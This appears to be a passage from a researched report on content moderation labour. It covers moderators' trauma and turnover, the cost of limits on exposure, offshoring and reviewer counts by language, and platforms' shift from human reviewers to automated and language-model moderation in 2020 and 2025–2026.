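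It would be better to follow the same people from the start. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) did this for 18 months with 311 moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employs the researchers. TaskUs gave the moderators paid time for a resilience programme that taught stress management. Among the 131 who completed all three surveys, secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50, a change that could be due to chance. Burnout rose slightly, from 16.9 to 18.0.

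These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the programme worked. There was no control group, and TaskUs screens applicants for psychological resilience. The other 180 moderators did not complete a third survey, and Savio and colleagues cannot tell which of them resigned, ignored the survey or joined too late to take it. As a rough check, the published averages for burnout at the second survey were 19.4 among the 180 and 17.7 among the 131 who stayed in the study. The somewhat higher burnout among the 180 is what one would expect if burnout had driven some of them to resign.

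### From symptoms to resignations

None of these studies counts how many moderators left because of their symptoms, and most of the direct evidence is testimony. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work in or around moderation. One participant described very high burnout and turnover, but nobody measured a rate.

The moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey had been in the role for 20.7 months on average. If the team's size was stable and everyone was equally likely to leave at any time, that would imply attrition of about 58% a year (12 ÷ 20.7). However, a company that had recently hired many people could have the same short average tenure even if nobody had left. In an earlier anonymous survey by the same researchers, the average was 51.8 months, which would imply attrition of about 23% a year.

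Outsourcing companies know their own turnover but have reasons to understate it. Investors sued TaskUs, alleging that it had falsely claimed low attrition when it sold shares in 2021. The investors' law firm, BFA (2025), announced a proposed settlement of $17.5 million. The settlement is a reason to be wary of company attrition figures that no outsider has checked, though it does not prove the allegation.

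Research on other distressing jobs suggests that trauma symptoms are a fairly weak reason for leaving. *Professional Quality of Life, Team Cohesion, Organizational Commitment, and Intent to Leave*, a survey of nursing staff, found a correlation of only 0.16 between secondary traumatic stress and the intention to leave, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Burnout was the strongest predictor. It often occurred alongside secondary traumatic stress, which no longer predicted a greater intention to leave once the researchers accounted for burnout. However, *Determinants of intention to leave among nurses and physicians*, a review of studies from the pandemic, lists PTSD and secondary trauma among the factors linked to wanting to leave, alongside heavy workloads, night shifts and low job satisfaction.

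Many people who intend to leave their jobs end up staying. *Factors affecting child welfare and protection workers' intention to quit*, a Norwegian study, cites a correlation of 0.45 between intention and actual turnover, and notes that leaving depends on money and on the other jobs available. If trauma symptoms cause departures only by making people want to leave, the correlation between symptoms and departures would be about 0.16 × 0.45, or 0.07. The estimate is very rough for moderators, who see worse things than most nurses do, and we can infer little from it about the few who become too ill to work. Still, if moderators are anything like nurses, trauma symptoms alone probably don't explain most of their turnover. Burnout may explain more, but it can come from workload as well as from what moderators see.

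### Pay, quotas and contracts

Moderators have many other reasons to leave. *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than forty. Some received up to half their pay as productivity bonuses. One in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, forcing moderators to watch at double or triple speed and skip breaks.

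Targets like these would wear people out even if every video were harmless, and they also increase exposure to harmful material. Moderators told the union that they rarely used tools that blur graphic images, because they needed to see the details to label the images correctly and their performance scores fell when they used the tools. Two moderators could switch off the worst material, but then received little or no work and no pay. The effects of the material and the quotas are therefore hard to separate, and surveys that cover only symptoms will tend to overstate the effect of the material.

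The way an organisation treats its staff can also make them want to leave without making them ill first. *Exploring key job demands and resources in Norwegian child mental health services* found that conflicting demands and a poor organisational climate each affected therapists' intention to leave more than burnout did.

Some moderators leave because the company does not renew their contracts. A TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that coworkers had learned of this two days before their contracts ended. These departures count towards attrition whatever the moderators' state of health. Other moderators are unwell but cannot leave. Many African moderators had moved to another country for the job, their work permits had expired, and they could not afford to move again or could not travel home. An office could therefore have few resignations even if its moderators were very distressed.

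Low pay also makes it easier for other employers to hire moderators away, though higher pay does not seem to prevent symptoms. Most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the international moderators earned $30,000 or less, yet almost the same share of each group had probable PTSD.

### When departures cause a shortage

Moderators train for only weeks, so a team that loses half its staff each year still keeps more than 90% of its capacity, as long as the operator can find replacements.

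Psychological harm could still reduce the supply of moderators in a way that ordinary turnover does not. An adjuster who leaves one insurer may work for another, but a moderator with PTSD may never moderate again. Suppose 60 people in a city read Burmese and could and would moderate. A platform employs 20 of them, and 10 a year leave the occupation for good. The platform will run out of replacements in four years unless more people become available. A better offer might bring in Burmese speakers from other jobs or cities, but eventually the platform would have to wait for people to learn the language, which takes years. If it were hiring English speakers, with thousands of potential applicants, the same losses would only add to its recruitment costs.

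The number of applicants can also overstate the number of people who would knowingly take the job. Several of the African moderators had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the work was only in training. Honest advertisements would attract fewer people, though perhaps a smaller share of them would leave. Some moderators seem to cope with the work. Of the 46 in Spence and DeMarco's survey who saw distressing material every day, 16 had low or healthy distress scores.

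### The cost of limiting exposure

The most direct protection is a limit on the time each moderator spends on the worst material. Suppose a platform's queue of such posts takes 240 hours a day to review. With 8-hour shifts and no limit, 30 people can handle it. If each person may spend only 3 hours a day on the queue, it takes 80 people, or 2.7 times as many. UNI Global Union proposes a limit of one hour a day and five a week, which would take 240 people.

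The platform may not need to hire the extra people, because moderators can spend the rest of the shift on other posts. With a 3-hour limit, the 80 moderators have 5 hours each left over, or 400 hours in total. If the platform has at least 400 hours of ordinary review to do, it needs no more staff than before, although more of them must learn to handle the difficult queue. In general, a limit of h hours in an 8-hour shift requires more staff only if distressing material makes up more than h/8 of all the work.

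| Daily limit per person | People needed for the queue | Share of all work above which the limit adds staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Never |
| 4 hours | 60 | 50% |
| 3 hours | 80 | 37.5% |
| 1 hour | 240 | 12.5% |

Automating the review of easy posts makes it more expensive to limit how long each moderator spends on distressing ones. Suppose 100 moderators do 800 hours of review a day, of which 240 are distressing. If each moderator can spend at most 3 hours a day on distressing posts, the platform needs at least 80 moderators, so the limit requires no extra staff. Then software takes over 400 hours of ordinary review. The remaining 400 hours are only enough work for 50 people, but the platform must still employ 80 to respect the limit. It can therefore reduce its staff by only a fifth after automating half the work.

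The savings from better retention would not cover the cost of the extra people. Even if the limit stopped all turnover, a team with 50% attrition and five weeks' training would recover only the 7.5% of capacity it had been losing. An operator with little other work to offer would need a different reason to adopt the limit, such as concern for its staff or fear of lawsuits.

The health benefit is also uncertain, because none of these studies compares moderators who worked under different limits. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, daily exposure was associated with higher distress, and a 3-hour daily limit raises the number of people who see the material every day from 30 to 80. If distress depends on how often moderators are exposed, it might be safer for each moderator to work on the queue for one full day a week. That would require 150 people in rotation over a five-day week.

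### Injury claims

Moderators who become ill can sometimes get compensation from the operator. Spence and DeMarco mention that a Spanish court ruled a moderator's mental illness work-related, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a lawsuit accusing it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a press report that doctors in Kenya, where moderators are also suing, have diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators. We cannot tell from the number of diagnoses alone how common the disorder is among moderators generally.

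The prospect of paying compensation for psychological harm raises the expected cost of employing a moderator. An operator can reduce that cost by limiting moderators' exposure to harmful content or by employing fewer of them, so successful claims could lead either to better protection or to less human review. Suing can also shut experienced moderators out of the work. One former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that moderation companies would not hire anyone who had sued a previous employer.

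The risk of litigation may be one reason the evidence is so thin. Spence and DeMarco point out that research on employees' mental health can expose a company to legal challenges, which gives it a reason to keep the results private. The company they studied would not let them share their data.

### Sparing people the work or improving it

It seems better to let software handle material that harms the people who review it. Meta has made a similar case for using AI on repetitive graphic content, and some moderators agree. One former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that people should not handle certain posts. Another moderator, who had worked on TikTok, doubted that AI could do everything and wanted a few moderators to check the dangerous queues and take long breaks.

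UNI Global Union replies that platforms will still need human judgement and should make the job bearable, with permanent contracts, independent therapists and no quotas for the worst material. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) gives priority to higher pay. The union expects better conditions to improve retention. This is plausible because many reasons for leaving are unrelated to the posts, but the union offers no turnover figures. Its best evidence is that moderators who felt adequately trained reported half as many mental health problems as those who did not, though healthier moderators may have been more satisfied with their training.

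Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, also object to treating people in this field only as victims. They interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals, whose work includes moderation and the policies behind it, and many said their motivation was protecting users. But most were or had been managers or directors, and all but two still worked in the technology industry, so the sample consists largely of people who coped with the work.

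The two positions are partly compatible, since a platform could let software remove obvious copies of known abuse videos and improve conditions for the people who judge the rest. They conflict over posts that are both harmful to watch and hard to judge, because sparing moderators from those posts means accepting the software's mistakes. A platform with no shortage of applicants would face the same choice, because it would have the same reason to protect its moderators.

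Removing the human check also does not end the exposure if people still have to label similar images to train the software or review them on appeal. Some of the moderators UNI Global Union interviewed believed they were already training AI systems, and said they could not leave the images blurred because this work required precision.

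## Offshoring: how lower wages abroad widen the supply, and where that stops

A platform that still needs human reviewers can hire them in countries where wages are lower, a practice economists call wage arbitrage. It can keep the saving or spend it on more reviewers. If it was short of reviewers only because it paid too little at home, offshoring can often end the shortage. Offshoring helps much less when reviewers must know a particular language, hold a local licence or see records that may not leave the country.

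### What an hour of review costs

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) compares moderators' pay in Colombia and the UK. The Colombians reviewed TikTok videos for an outsourcing company six days a week, some for as little as £235 a month. Moderators in the UK earned about £2,000 a month. Assuming eight-hour days, and a five-day week in the UK, that is £1.13 an hour in Colombia and £11.54 in the UK.

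*Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (Perrigo, 2022) reports that the lowest-paid Facebook moderators at the contractor Sama took home about $2.20 an hour after the rise. *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025) reports that moderators employed by Meta's contractors in Ghana earned a base wage of £65 a month. That is about 38 pence an hour for a 40-hour week, before performance bonuses.

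The comparison with Colombia probably overstates the wage gap, because it uses the lowest Colombian wage but a typical British one. But even if the average Colombian moderator earned twice the lowest wage, one British salary would pay for four of them.

The operator in the earlier example had to raise its wage bill from $400 an hour to $918 to hire 14 more moderators locally. If it instead hires the 14 in Nairobi at $2.20 an hour, and the contractor charges three times that to cover taxes, offices, supervisors and profit, they cost $92 an hour and the total is $492. Each additional moderator costs $6.60 an hour instead of $37, partly because the local moderators don't need a raise. The $518 an hour that local hiring would have added could pay for 78 moderators in Nairobi.

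Applicants do not seem to be scarce in Kenya. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that so many Kenyans have entered data work, which includes moderation and labelling, that jobs have become hard to find. In a survey of 57 of these workers, average earnings from their main employer or platform were around $200 a month.

Lower wages can also let an operator afford a check it would otherwise call too expensive. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that reviewing 80% of hateful tweets in eight languages would cost about 16.6% of Twitter's annual revenue, if three people looked at each tweet and each person reviewed 100 an hour. If wages make up nearly all of that cost, hiring reviewers at half the wage would cut it to about 8.3%.

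### Reviewers by language

The savings depend on finding people abroad who can read the posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives these numbers for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. The table compares some of them with the number of Facebook users in the country where most of the language's speakers live.

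| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in the main country | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 |
| German | 635 | 32.9 million | 19 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 6 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 5 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 |
| Estonian | 3 | Under 1 million | Over 3 |
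| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million | Over 1 |
| Irish | 0 | 3.4 million, mostly English-speaking | 0 |

Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks (168 ÷ 40). Latvian and Estonian have only three reviewers each, so there must be hours when nobody is on duty for each language, and one resignation removes a third of a team. Hiring in Nairobi or Manila, where wages are lower, doesn't help because hardly anyone there reads Latvian.

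Meta could surely find a fourth Latvian-language reviewer in Latvia, where Facebook has over a million users, most of whom presumably read the language. But it would have to pay Latvian wages, or pay someone to move. Any shortage is therefore still pay-limited, even though Meta can't relieve it by hiring in a country with lower wages.

The contractor Telus employed more than 2,000 people in Barcelona who moderated Meta's platforms in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that, according to a union's lawsuit, their wages varied with the language they worked in. The union calls this discrimination by language and origin. Wages would also be expected to vary if some languages were harder to recruit for, and both explanations could be true.

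Much of the work does not require knowing a particular language. Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which they can judge without reading, and it can put them wherever labour is cheapest. TikTok has moved in the same direction. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, reports that in the first half of 2024 the company cut its English, French and German moderators in the EU and added people not tied to a language. It had no moderators for Maltese or Irish.

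### Counting speakers

The published moderator counts are inexact. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci audited the reports for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) and found that platforms may count a moderator once for every language they know. X, formerly Twitter, listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who were not tied to any language, without explaining what they did. The table leaves out Meta's Spanish and Portuguese reviewers, by far its largest teams, because they also review posts from outside the EU.

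Some gaps are too large for counting methods to explain. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 lists 1,275 moderators, of whom 1,117 work primarily in English. One works primarily in Italian and two more have it as a secondary language, for 8.2 million users in Italy. The report lists no Dutch speaker, although X had 8.4 million users in the Netherlands. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* estimates from reports for 2023 and 2024 that about 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language, compared with about 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat.

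X could have hired them. Meta had 343 reviewers for Italian and 111 for Dutch in 2025, so people with these skills will take the job. X also made very little use of the large and inexpensive supply of Spanish-speaking reviewers, even though Colombian moderators work in Spanish for little more than £1 an hour. Relative to the volume of posts, X assigned only about 7% as many moderators to Spanish as to English. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Twitter's staff could review roughly 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish, against 25% in German.

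An operator with no reviewers who speak a language can machine-translate posts and give them to reviewers who read English, which is a form of dilution. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* tested this by showing people posts in Mandarin and in English translation and asking whether they broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers reading the translations judged the posts' harmfulness differently from native speakers reading the originals.

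Sharing a language may not be enough either. A moderator in Bogotá can easily read a post from Madrid but may not recognise a Spanish politician's nickname, or know that a harmless-looking phrase is a banned group's slogan. An operator can teach some of this, but changes in local references are harder to follow from a distance, especially during an election, when they happen every week.

### Insurance claims

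Professional licences are a firmer barrier to offshoring than language. In the knee case, a clerk in Manila could find the physiotherapy dates in the scanned letter and enter them in the file for a fraction of an American wage. But if the law requires a locally licensed physician to decide on a refusal, the clerk cannot make that decision.

Even where licensing limits who can review files, offshoring can help the licensed reviewers handle more of them. Suppose a physician spends 12 minutes on each file, 8 of them looking for documents. If a clerk abroad does the search, the physician can decide 15 files an hour instead of 5. But the physician then depends on the clerk, and if the clerk misses a key letter, the patient is no better off than with the software alone.

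An insurer can, by contrast, train claims examiners abroad, but the training takes a year. Suppose an insurer with 100 experienced examiners opens a second site with 100 trainees, each of whom takes up half of an experienced examiner's time. Teaching occupies 50 of the original staff, so for a year the insurer pays both teams and gets the work of 50. It may save a great deal of money afterwards, but an insurer that is already behind on its claims will fall further behind first. Moving 20 posts at a time would take only 10 examiners away from their claims, but the transfer would take five years.

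Privacy rules can also keep files in the country. Some American states, for example, forbid contractors to export records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

### Alerts at banks

Banks have a similar division of labour in compliance, the work of making sure they follow the law. Their software checks customers' names against sanctions lists and looks for payments that might be money laundering, and analysts then review the alerts. For many name matches, analysts only need to compare birth dates and addresses, which a bank could probably teach people in almost any country to do in weeks. Judging whether a customer's payments make sense takes more experience and often some knowledge of local businesses.

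Secrecy rules limit the work a bank can send abroad. American law bars a bank from disclosing that it has reported a customer's transactions as suspicious, so the bank must be careful about who sees the file. An office in another country may be able to clear simple alerts but have to send the rest back.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, so it doesn't require banks or insurers to report how many analysts or examiners they employ. Compliance staffing tends to become public when a regulator finds fault with it. In 2018 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network penalised U.S. Bank, which had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software to match its staffing. A cap like this hides a shortage, because analysts appear to keep up while suspicious payments never reach them.

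If analysts took three months to learn the job and 30% of them left each year, a compliance team would keep 89% of its capacity, assuming the same teaching load as before. Based on these invented numbers, an offshore team clearing simple alerts would probably lose only slightly more capacity to turnover than a moderation team does.

### Whether offshoring creates its own turnover

Low wages abroad may cause some of the turnover that keeps operators recruiting. Mark Graham, who directs the labour research group Fairwork, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that companies can move moderation jobs so easily that they create a "race to the bottom" on wages and conditions. A contractor that raises pay risks losing its client to a cheaper competitor. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, based on 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines,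 similarly blames the power of the companies at the top of the chain for informal employment and intense pressure to meet targets.

Contractors seem to have some room to raise pay. Sama raised its Facebook moderators' pay by 30% to 50% two weeks after *Time* magazine published an investigation into their conditions. The timing suggests that the company was responding to bad publicity, not a lack of applicants.

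Pay this low probably leads to high turnover. About a third of X's moderators in 2024 had been in their current role for less than a year, though recent hiring or transfers could also explain that. Even 50% attrition would not necessarily leave operators short of moderators, because it reduces a team's capacity by only 7.5%. If doubling everyone's pay stopped all departures, the operator would pay twice as much for about 8% more work. Most operators will prefer to keep replacing people, as long as applicants keep coming.

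The objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about how operators treat workers than as an explanation of shortages. It explains shortages better for small languages, where replacements are harder to find.

### Lawsuits, unions and closures

Another objection is that cheap supply is unreliable because workers organise and sue, with Kenya as the main example. Coda Story reports that more than 150 moderators there announced a drive to form a union in May 2023, and that more than 180 were suing Meta for $1.6 billion over pay, conditions and other complaints. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that a Kenyan court allowed a case over mass layoffs to proceed against a platform. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that a separate group of 30 former moderators is claiming 3.6 billion shillings.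 Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, describes the dispute as ongoing in November 2026.

In these accounts, the companies caused the interruptions, and none describes posts going unreviewed because moderators went on strike. Facebook's moderators in Kenya lost their jobs after speaking publicly about their conditions. They then went to court, and Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where moderators have since sued as well. In February 2026 Meta ended another contract with Sama, for moderation and AI training work, and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs.

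In Barcelona, too, the link between workers' legal action and their layoffs is disputed. Telus dismissed 2,062 people in 2025 when Meta ended its contract. According to the lawsuit, more than half of them had already started legal action over pay, and some over the psychological effects of the work. The union FIST says the layoffs were retaliation and wants the court to reinstate everyone. Lawyers for Meta and Telus say the reasons were economic. At the hearing in September 2026, the court gave no date for a decision.

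Whatever the court decides, closures like these can destroy a supply of reviewers that took years to gather. Many of the African moderators had moved to Nairobi for the job, and the contractor sold their language skills as part of its service. WageIndicator reports that some of the workers who lost their jobs in 2026 now plan to return to their home countries. An operator that wanted to reopen the site could soon find new English speakers but might have to search several countries for speakers of the other languages.

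Unstable demand has the same effect on a smaller scale. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former Nairobi moderator says her employer repeatedly left her "on the bench" for months without a stable income. People in that position will take other work if they can find it, and may not be available when the contractor needs them again.

### Written rules as training data

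Offshoring may also prepare the work for automation. A supervisor in California cannot guide a moderator in Accra in person, so the operator has to write down what counts as a violation in enough detail for strangers to apply it consistently. It also records every decision to check quality and pay bonuses. These records match a large number of posts to the rules they broke, which is the data engineers need to train a classifier.

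Meta says its reviewers label each violation with the policy behind the decision, and that it uses these labels to improve its software. Before launching a new system, Meta runs it without letting it act and has reviewers check what it would have done. X also trains its models partly on its moderators' decisions.

Meta's removals from Facebook in the EU give some support to the idea that work that is easy to offshore is also easy to automate. In the first half of 2025, software alone made 94% of the removals for adult nudity and sexual activity, which is the material Meta's language-independent reviewers handle. The share was 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying, which often depends on who is speaking to whom, and 11% for violence and incitement. Graphic violence doesn't fit the pattern well, because software made only 44% of those removals even though reviewing them probably requires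 little language.

Still, the scale of the work probably matters more than distance. A platform that reviews millions of posts would need written rules and records even if all its moderators sat in one building. Moderators in Dublin or Seattle also follow written rules and label what they remove, so their decisions train software just as well. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, which is not a cheap location.

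### Replacing reviewers who were already cheap

A shortage of people is unlikely to be the reason an operator automates the work of reviewers who earn $2.20 an hour. Kenya had more data workers than jobs for them in 2026, and some of those with jobs were waiting to be assigned work.

Software may now be even cheaper than moderators in low-wage countries. A moderator who costs $6.60 an hour with overheads and reviews 100 posts an hour costs 6.6 cents a post. Software has to cost less than that, including the cost of its mistakes. In 2022, an expert told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that using AI to moderate video required too much computing to be affordable. Social Media Today reports that in the first half of 2026, software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the EU without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.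 *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed moderators are contesting the cuts.

But wages may be the smaller part of what a low-paid reviewer costs. The $1.6 billion claim in Kenya comes to nearly $9 million for each moderator. A Sama moderator took home $439 a month, so even a 1% chance of paying the claim in full would give Meta an expected cost per moderator equal to about 17 years of that pay. Courts rarely award the full amount claimed, and this calculation only illustrates the proportions. An operator with no shortage of reviewers could still reasonably stop employing people at $2.20 an hour because of lawsuits, bad publicity or concern for their health, or because it thinks software does the job faster or better.

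Small languages are the exception, because the software may be doing work that nobody was available to do. Meta listed no Irish reviewers in 2025, but it reported that it later restored 6.3% of the Irish-language posts its software had acted on, a figure it publishes as an indicator of error. For Spanish, which had over 3,000 reviewers, the figure was 20.6%. The software is unlikely to be three times as accurate in Irish, since a low rate can also mean that few people complained, or that whoever handled the complaints could not read the posts well enough to see the mistake.

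## Content moderation with fewer people: the 2020 absence and the 2026 replacement

Social media companies have twice handed much of their moderators' work to software. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic kept moderators out of their offices and left the companies short of reviewers. In 2025 and 2026, Meta and TikTok chose to replace many moderators who were available to work, so a shortage probably had nothing to do with those cuts.

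### Moderators sent home

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all sent moderators home in March 2020. Higher pay could not have brought them back while offices were unsafe, and most could not simply continue their work from home. *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* (Gerrard, 2020) cites a press report that the job is often difficult or impossible to do from home. According to the digital rights group EFF, the companies wanted to protect users' privacy and moderators' wellbeing. A moderator at home might have had to watch a video of a killing, or read a stranger's private messages, with family in the room.

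Normally, YouTube's software flags videos that may break the rules and sends them to reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers clear millions of these videos every quarter. With far fewer reviewers, YouTube had to decide what to do with flagged videos that nobody would look at.

Suppose software scores every video from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break the rules. The platform automatically removes videos that score above 90 and keeps those that score below 50. Reviewers check the 500 videos a day that score in between, and find that 300 break the rules and 200 are harmless. If the reviewers stay home, the platform has to decide all 500 automatically. Of these 500 videos, 250 score above 70, and 220 of those break the rules, as do 80 of the 250 that score lower.

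| Treatment of the 500 uncertain videos | Harmless videos removed | Harmful videos left up |
|---|---|---|
| People review them all, without mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Remove them all | 200 | 0 |
| Leave them all up | 0 | 300 |
| Remove those above 70 | 30 | 80 |

A threshold of 70 gives the fewest mistakes. Moving it in either direction reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Reviewers can reduce both kinds because they notice things the score leaves out, such as whether a violent clip comes from a news programme. The platform could also hold uncertain videos back until a reviewer is free, but for someone who posted a harmless video, that amounts to a removal of unknown length.

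### More removals at YouTube

YouTube chose to remove more content and accept lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The table's figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
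| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the rise in the share of successful appeals from 25% to 50% does not mean that half of all removals were mistakes. But appeals rose by 159,000 from the previous quarter and reinstatements by 120,000, so about three quarters of the additional appeals were justified if the rest succeeded at the previous rate.

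Appeals probably understate the increase in mistaken removals. Uploaders appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, although more of the removals seem to have been wrong. One likely reason is that YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, so uploaders had less reason to appeal those removals.

YouTube kept people on appeals and gave appeals extra resources. So in most cases it removed the human check before a decision took effect but kept the one afterwards. These figures describe the classifiers of 2020 and are a poor guide to the accuracy of the language models platforms use now.

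### Fewer removals, and no appeals, at Facebook and Instagram

Facebook and Instagram mostly erred in the other direction, removing too little. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reports that their removals of child sexual abuse material fell by almost half and removals of suicide-related posts fell by 79%. Facebook had said that human reviewers would continue to handle posts about suicide and self-injury, but this evidently did not keep removals at their usual level.

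Terrorist content was an exception. According to EFF, Facebook removed 8.7 million posts as terrorist content in the second quarter, up from 6.3 million in the first. It later restored 533,000 of them, up from 199,200, so the share restored rose from 3.2% to 6.1%. Facebook was removing too much in this category while probably removing too little in others. Perhaps its software was better at matching known propaganda than at detecting posts by suicidal users.

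Instagram also lost appeals, its second check on removals. It recorded none in the second quarter, after telling users it might not consider them. In the first quarter, it removed about a million images as child nudity or sexual exploitation and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second, it removed about half a million and restored 10. At the earlier rate, it would have restored about 8,000, so thousands of harmless images probably stayed down because nobody was available to review appeals.

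### Bringing reviewers back

Moderation centres were reopening by mid-May. In September, Tubefilter reported that YouTube was bringing back more reviewers. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said the company relied on them for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

Some effects of the absence may have continued after moderators returned. Gerrard points out that when platforms restrict hashtags such as #proana, which promotes anorexia, users respond with variants such as #proanaaa. People have to find the variants and add them to the list of restricted hashtags, so moderators who had been away for months would have returned to an outdated list.

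Of the four kinds of shortage, the one in 2020 most resembled the time-limited kind. If YouTube had doubled moderators' pay in March, it would have had hardly any more of them at work in April, because both existing moderators and new hires needed a safe place to work. Training was not the obstacle, since existing moderators already knew the job and new ones could have learned it in weeks. The shortage eased as offices reopened, and YouTube's decision to bring people back suggests that it had not wanted to manage without them.

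### Meta's language models

Five years later, Meta had a different reason to use fewer moderators. According to the American public radio station WYSU (2025), the company wrote in May 2025 that large language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take written rules into account when evaluating a post.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce AI systems "over the next few years", wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that supply its moderators. People would still write the policies, evaluate the software and make the most serious decisions, such as whether to report a user to the police or uphold the closure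 of an account.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year.

Meta says it is replacing reviewers with AI to improve quality. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that in tests since March, Meta's models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. The gain was much larger for posts soliciting sex, where Meta found that its software caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the tests are comparable, the 13% average means the gain must be much smaller in other areas, and the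 models may still do worse than people on some policies.

An average like this would not justify replacing people everywhere, and Meta does not claim it would. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before letting it make decisions. That is a demanding test if Meta applies it to each policy separately. Meta rejects criticism from some employees, who told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance.

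### How much Meta might save

The newspaper's sources also said that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its enormous investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason.

Savings on that scale are hard to reconcile with what is public about the workforce. If an outside moderator costs Meta an average of $50,000 a year, a high estimate given wages in Nairobi or Bogotá, Meta would need to cut 40,000 full-time moderators to save $2 billion. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* puts the number of its contract reviewers in the thousands. The estimate may include savings on other work for which Meta also uses these models, such as customer support, or the informants may have exaggerated.

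Even so, Meta was looking for savings. A week before the March announcement, Reuters reported that the company was planning to lay off 20% or more of its staff to offset the cost of AI, according to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*. Meta called the story speculative, but that spring it announced layoffs of about 10%.

When software is both cheaper and more accurate than reviewers, Meta could be choosing it for either reason or both. Its choices where software is cheaper but less accurate would be more informative. By its own rule, Meta should keep human reviewers in those cases, but its employees' complaints suggest that it may not always do so.

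### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has given several reasons for cutting moderation jobs. In 2025 it put more than 400 London jobs at risk, about a third of them in a team that handles work such as data labelling. TikTok told Parliament that the plans were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation (Quinn, *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts*). It also mentioned sparing moderators from graphic material. The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, said TikTok had no proper business case and accused it of union-busting, which TikTok denied.

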